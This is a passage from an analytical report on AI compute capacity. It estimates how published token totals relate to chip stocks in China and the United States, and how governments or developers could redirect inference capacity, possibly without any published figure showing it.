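Token counts avoid some weaknesses of chip counts, which don't reflect better software and include hardware that is broken, badly connected or not yet installed. China's official computing capacity grew by 18% in the first quarter of 2026, from 1.59 million to 1.88 million petaflops, while Liu's token total grew by 40%. If both figures are right, Chinese operators were getting about a fifth more tokens from each unit of capacity by the end of the quarter, a gain that the capacity figures alone don't show.

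Tokens from undeclared chips can also appear in a published total. An analyst who assumes a maximum number of tokens per chip can turn the total into a minimum number of chips in use:

$$\text{minimum chips in use} = \frac{\text{tokens per day}}{\text{highest plausible tokens per chip per day}}$$

If this minimum exceeded the number of chips a country was known to have, some of its hardware would have to be undeclared or abroad. China's 500 trillion tokens a day don't imply that. The fourth section estimated that they require between 280,000 and 1.9 million H800s. The high estimate would use all the capacity in the official March count, but the low one would use only 15% of it. Under the low estimate, China would have to process about 3,400 trillion tokens a day before the total implied any extra chips. Use would reach that level by early 2027 if it kept quadrupling every six months, but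 by then China would also have more chips and better software.

The minimum number of chips implied by a token total can be far below the real number, and the size of the gap varies widely. Serving Google's 105 trillion tokens a day would take 245,000 H800s at DeepSeek's rate, but Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, 16 times as many. China's stock is only 1.5 times the 1.2 million chips implied by its June total. Ranking the two by these minimums would put China almost five times ahead, although Google has more than twice as much computing power.

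The test could work better for a single company, because an analyst can learn more about its models and known hardware. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is a candidate. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. A count of chips at known data centres could easily miss servers like these, but any token total that Moonshot published for its own service would include their output. Moonshot's models are open, so other companies also run them, and the analyst would have to leave out the tokens those companies process, many of them on American chips.

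## How much capacity could be redirected, and would the figures show it?

A government that suddenly needed more inference could draw on four groups of chips: those that sit idle all day, those that are free only at quiet hours, those doing work that can wait (training, research and batch jobs), and those serving customers whom the owner could cut off. The table shows how redirecting each group would change a company's published figures, assuming the company doesn't count the government's tokens.

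| Capacity moved | Reported tokens | Model revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Chips idle all day | No change | No change |
| Chips free at quiet hours | No change | No change, or a small loss of discounted sales |
| Training and research | No change | No change until a new model arrives late |
| Customers' batch jobs | Fall | Falls slightly, because batch prices are low |
| Free users | Fall | Almost no change |
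| Paying customers | Fall | Falls, unless prices rise |

### Idle chips

China seemed to have many idle chips in 2025. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) relays an MIT Technology Review investigation that cited Chinese news outlets as saying up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. In a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), four sources put utilisation of Chinese data centres at around 20 to 30%. Local governments and investors had built ahead of demand, often in remote western provinces, because they expected state bodies to become customers. Reuters counted over 100 cancelled projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

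Neither estimate covers all of China's AI chips. The 80% applies only to new facilities, and the 20 to 30% probably includes many centres that do ordinary computing. But an analyst who watched only token counts would have seen no sign of the problem, because use of Doubao grew more than tenfold that year.

By April 2026 the large companies were short of chips. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes developers and cloud companies slowing their services, rationing access and raising prices. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June that the company had never had quite enough computing power. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, mainly because it couldn't buy enough chips.

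It is less clear whether the idle centres have filled up. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at a subsidiary of the server maker Sugon, told Guiyang Daily that utilisation across a network run from Zhengzhou had risen from under 50% to full load after operators began moving work between centres and away from busy hours. Sugon has an interest in that claim, which covers only the centres on that network. CAICT's April 2026 report on AI computing services still lists the poor matching of supply and demand as a constraint. Tencent could therefore be short of capacity while chips sit idle in Xinjiang, where most of the state's spending on such centres went in early 2025.

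The American-led rental market was also tight in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left to rent, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. But a booked chip isn't necessarily in use. SemiAnalysis also heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters, which suggests some had rented more than they needed.

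Other chips carry no load because they have not been switched on yet. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, 12 million to 16 million were running. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Chips awaiting installation could therefore help a government within months, but not within a day.

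### Rarely used models

Even a busy service can have chips that do little work. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio, which offers customers thousands of models. Among the 779 models whose traffic they measured, the least popular 94% received 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 chips.

The waste arises because a model's weights must be in a chip's memory before it can answer. Models in the study averaged 25 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte chip could hold two or three. Earlier systems tried to share chips by swapping models in and out, but they waited for each request to finish before switching. If requests for each of *M* models arrive at random at a rate *λ*, and each takes a time *T* to serve, the average number of models in use at any moment is:

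$$M \times (1 - e^{-\lambda T})$$

At Alibaba's average rate, each model received one request about every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it. Nearly half of the models were therefore in use at any moment, and a system that couldn't interrupt them needed almost one chip for every two models.

Aegaeon can pause a model between two tokens, load another and return to the first before the user notices a delay. In tests it served up to seven models per chip. Alibaba then used it to serve 47 models, which cut the number of Nvidia H20s they needed from 1,192 to 213. Average utilisation rose from 13–34% to 48%. It didn't rise further because Alibaba keeps extra chips for peaks in demand and breakdowns.

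If Alibaba could make the same 82% saving on all its rarely used models, it would free about 4,400 chips, or 15% of the 30,000, without changing its token count. It has probably made some of that saving already, since Alibaba Cloud (2025) says that Model Studio uses Aegaeon's core techniques. The method saves far fewer chips on popular models, whose chips are already busy most of the time.

### Quiet hours

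In early 2025 DeepSeek moved servers from inference to research and training at night, as the section on prices described. In the figures that Atlas Cloud reproduces, inference used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, so the share of peak capacity that was free, averaged over the day, was:

$$1 - \frac{226.75}{278} \approx 18\%$$

A government that took these chips would delay DeepSeek's next model but would leave its users and its token count alone.

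Other companies may have more slack. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts traffic and adjusts the number of copies of each model in each region. For more than 10 million real requests made to a cloud service over a week, it cut the chip-hours needed by 25%.

An analyst can't get a national total by adding up the slack of individual models. *C2CServe* (2026) examined three weeks of traffic to 89 models at Alibaba and found that one model's peak often coincided with another's idle period, so total demand was smoother than demand for any single model. Sharing chips between models uses up some of that slack, but it can't remove the night-time dip in demand if most users live in one time zone, as they do in China. Demand from Google's worldwide users is probably flatter.

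A daily token total does not show these patterns. If a company published hourly totals, an analyst could at least compare the average with the peak. Night discounts give a rough indication of them (see the section on prices).

### Work that can wait

Training and research occupy far more computing than the night-time dip frees. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 the research share was larger, and most of it went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Experiments are fairly easy to postpone. Because a company regularly saves the model's state during a final training run, it can also pause that run with little lost work, but the pause delays the release.

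Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 give the five largest American developers a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
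| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If all five split their computing as OpenAI did, about 3 million H100-equivalents were used for research and training. That is slightly more than all the computing ChinaTalk counted for Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

The five developers used between 38% and 51% of the AI computing in operation worldwide, depending on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI thinks the rest served smaller developers, open models, and systems for biology, robotics and recommendations. Recommendation systems alone took about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Token totals don't normally include recommendation systems, so redirecting those chips wouldn't lower any token count, but it could cost Meta a lot of advertising revenue.

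Companies have already shown that they can move computing quickly. Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work across departments during the 2026 Spring Festival to free chips for its models, according to a summary that Caixin labels as AI-generated. Microsoft and Tencent have also put their own products ahead of cloud customers. In a much larger transfer, xAI, now part of SpaceX, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. The site accounted for nearly half of the computing xAI had at the end of 2025.

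### Customers who could be cut off

Free users are the easiest to cut off because they have no contracts and bring in little money. ByteDance could shut out many Doubao users for a week and lose almost no revenue, but the drop in tokens could be huge. Google's position would be different because advertising pays for the AI answers in its search engine.

Companies also limit paying customers when they run short of capacity. According to Caixin's summary, Zhipu cut sales of its coding plan in January 2026 to 20% of the previous level, and Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April. Limiting new sales is quicker and cheaper than breaking existing contracts, but it slows the growth of token use without necessarily reducing it.

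### A worked example

China's government put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (2.185 million petaflops) at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If the figure uses 16-bit arithmetic, as the March figure did, it equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

Nobody outside the government knows how much of that capacity goes to each use, so the shares below are assumptions. The percentages that a determined government could redirect in each period are also assumptions, and they allow for the obstacles described in the next part.

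| Use | Share of stock | H100e | Movable in a day | In a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle all day | 20% | 440,000 | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Free at quiet hours | 10% | 220,000 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Training, research and batch jobs | 30% | 660,000 | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Customers who could be cut off | 25% | 550,000 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Essential services and safety margin | 15% | 330,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
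| **Total moved** | | | **473,000** | **1.24 million** | **1.66 million** |

At DeepSeek's 2025 rate of 428 million tokens per chip per day, the capacity redirected within a day could process about 200 trillion tokens daily. The capacity redirected within a month could process about 530 trillion, slightly more than China's reported total for June. Some of this capacity would be available only at night.

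The share of chips that are idle makes little difference to how many this government could redirect. If only 5% were idle and the other uses grew in proportion, it could move 459,000 H100-equivalents in a day and 1.23 million in a month. If 60% were idle, as the reports from 2025 might suggest, it could move 512,000 in a day and 1.28 million in a month. The totals are similar because this government can also take chips that are in use. A government that could only rent idle chips would get 12 times as many if 60% were idle as it would if 5% were.

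Over a year, the government could also reserve some new chips before they had any other users. China plans to reach 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030, which requires growth of about 40% a year. At that rate it would add almost 900,000 H100-equivalents in the first year. If capacity grew by 177% again, the new chips would outnumber the existing stock.

### What stands in the way

**Memory and networking.** A very large model such as Kimi K2.6 needs several chips with fast links between them, so a small centre with old hardware may be unable to run it. Where the hardware is suitable, switching models is quick. Xiang and colleagues found that an unoptimised switch could take tens of seconds, while with Aegaeon it usually took less than one. Their tests used fairly small models, and larger ones take longer to load.

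Many Chinese centres mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones such as Huawei's Ascend, and the two kinds need different software. In 2025 Chen Yili of CAICT described a future cloud service whose users would state how much computing they needed without worrying about which chips supplied it. CAICT still listed incompatible hardware as a constraint in April 2026. Tong says that matching different kinds of work to the right chips and storage is a very complex optimisation problem, and that the distance between data and chips makes it harder.

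**Location.** Distant chips are more suitable for test-time scaling than for most commercial services. Network delay matters for financial trading or live conversation, but it would make no practical difference to a model that spends an hour reasoning about one problem. China set a target of 20 milliseconds or less for the delay between its computing hubs by 2025. A project manager told Reuters in July 2025 that many remote centres still missed it. By May 2026 the eight national hubs had broadly reached it, according to Huanqiu, and the hub in Chengdu and Chongqing averaged 12.4 milliseconds.

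Epoch AI notes that customers have reserved much of the world's computing through long-term cloud contracts. A new user may have to buy out those customers, as Anthropic in effect did at Colossus 1. This can be very expensive, but it shows that reserved computing can still be redirected if someone is willing to pay.

These obstacles affect training more than inference. A training run needs thousands of similar chips in constant communication, whereas inference can run on separate servers that each attempt a different problem, or the same problem many times. A government that wanted many parallel attempts could therefore use different types of chips in scattered locations, as long as each group of chips could hold the model.

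### What governments could order

In the United States, the main law for redirecting capacity is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. The president can also direct the allocation of materials, services and facilities. The act protects companies from damages if obeying such an order makes them break another contract, which would help a cloud provider whose chips were all reserved. But Congress wrote it for the factories and raw materials of the Korean War, so a company might challenge an order to hand over a large part of its computing. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

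In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to require reports from the developers of the most powerful models and the owners of very large clusters. The order did not require them to provide computing time, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

China has broader powers to take property. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition facilities and equipment once it has ordered mobilisation, and owners must comply but receive compensation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even without mobilisation. It obliges organisations to assist intelligence work and allows intelligence officers to requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. It is unclear whether an AI server would count as communications equipment.

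The Chinese government could probably do more than its formal powers suggest. It controls the country's three main telecoms companies, so it could direct their data centres without requisitioning them. One of them, China Mobile, has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily. By comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, though China Mobile's figure includes sites it has yet to build. Private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba also depend on official goodwill for licences and chip imports. If the US government needed capacity quickly, it might find it simpler to pay companies for it than to compel them to provide it.

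Neither government can easily control chips abroad. This matters more for China, whose companies rent about a third of their computing from foreign data centres, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

### China's national computing network

China is also building a system that could make computing capacity easier to redirect. CGTN describes a national network that would join data centres and supercomputers and allocate their capacity on demand, like a power grid. The government has made it a key infrastructure project for 2026 to 2030. In 2025 officials were planning a state-run cloud service to sell surplus capacity, and standard connections to link public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

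The network has made progress since then. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and major regions, and a national platform that lists over 2,000 computing products. China Daily adds that the industry ministry has approved 17 regional connection nodes and now monitors computing power nationwide.

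So far the network resembles a marketplace more than a chain of command. A 2026 notice from Shanghai's data bureau invites suppliers to join the city's platform but doesn't require them to. Those that apply must report the type and amount of their computing, let the platform schedule it and provide a stable service to local users, normally for at least a year. Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang sells computing, argued in China Securities Journal that customers should decide how to combine capacity from different clouds, because they care most about the cost.

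Even a voluntary network would help in an emergency, because officials would know where the idle chips were and the software to send work to them would already exist. If companies report their utilisation honestly, the monitoring also gives the government utilisation data that outside analysts lack. It probably covers local-government centres and telecoms companies more fully than it covers ByteDance's or Alibaba's own clusters, which hold many of the most useful chips.

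### What a diversion would look like from outside

If a government took chips away from customers, the first signs would probably be slower replies and tighter usage limits. Prices might rise next, and the next reported token totals might show little or no growth. If it took chips from training, new models would be released later than planned.

All of these also happen when demand grows faster than supply. In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies limited usage, raised prices and withdrew products, and DeepSeek's service failed for nearly 12 hours in late March, according to Caixin's summary. Surging demand from coding agents explains all of this without any diversion of capacity, so an analyst who treated rationing as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

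Flat token growth would be a stronger sign of diversion, but rapid growth can hide a large one. CAICT's count quadrupled in the six months to June 2026, which is about 26% a month. If the government had taken a fifth of the chips that serve customers, the total would have fallen by a fifth and then recovered within a month if growth had continued at that rate. Official figures have usually come out three or more months apart, so they might have missed the fall.

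The same applies to Google's API rate, which rose from 22 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute between the second and third quarters of 2026. Had Google diverted a fifth of that service's capacity, it might have reported about 26 billion, still a rise of 16%. Investors would probably have blamed the slower growth on a shortage of chips, which Pichai had already mentioned in July.

Timing could help distinguish a government diversion from a shortage caused by growing demand. A shortage usually builds over weeks and affects the most popular services first. A government order might make several companies tighten their limits within a few days, without a holiday or a popular new product to explain it. Diversion would be a more likely explanation if the companies were still receiving new chips. Foreign hosts of the same open models could provide a comparison, because an order in China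 wouldn't reduce their capacity. These signs would still be weak if the government moved slowly or took only new chips.

Delayed releases are even harder to interpret, because developers postpone models over disappointing results or safety concerns and rarely announce firm dates in advance. Outsiders also can't tell from token counts when training begins. When Pichai announced the rise in API traffic in July 2026, he also said that Google had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4, which the traffic figures alone would not have shown.

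### A diversion that changes no published figure

A developer could greatly increase its private use of AI without reducing the computing capacity that serves its customers. Suppose it has 1 million H100-equivalents and devotes half of them to training and research. If it paused half of that work, it could use the freed 250,000 H100-equivalents to run a model it hasn't released.

If a developer moved chips from training to running models internally, its API traffic, revenue and chip count would stay the same. So would its spending, because it pays the same rent for a chip whether the chip trains models or runs them. Its electricity use would change little. The move could show up in published figures only if the developer counted and reported its internal tokens, and no company has regularly published such a count. Google's monthly total might include its own engineers' use, but Pichai's description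 leaves this unclear.

DeepSeek's experience, described in the fourth section, implies about 160 million output tokens per chip per day, so the private load on the 250,000 chips could reach 40 trillion output tokens a day. That is nearly as many as the 46 trillion input and output tokens that Google's APIs handled daily in the third quarter of 2026. If the unreleased model needed ten times as much computing per token, the chips could still generate 4 trillion a day.

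Test-time scaling could turn that capacity into better results. Under Toby Ord's rule of thumb from the first section, a hundred times more inference on a problem is worth roughly 25 times more computing in pre-training, though the benefit varies by task. Suppose the public version of a model spends 100,000 output tokens on a hard problem and the developer privately allows 10 million. The number of chips needed depends on how many problems it tackles each day:

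| Problems a day | Chips needed, model like DeepSeek's | Chips needed, model with ten times the computing per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 630 |
| 100,000 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 1 million | 63,000 | 630,000 |

A developer could therefore get a large gain on a thousand important problems with a few hundred chips. That load is too small to show up in any national figure, and the developer could take the chips from research without noticeably delaying its next model. Even an exact count of a country's chips would not show that someone had begun using some of them this way.

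National capacity matters more when a government wants the same gain on a million problems a day, for example to search for flaws in a very large amount of software. With the more demanding model, that would take 630,000 chips, which is over a quarter of China's official stock but only about a fifth of what the five American developers were probably using for research and training. China might have to ration its commercial services to free that many chips within a month. The American developers could free them by postponing research, which their customers might not notice.
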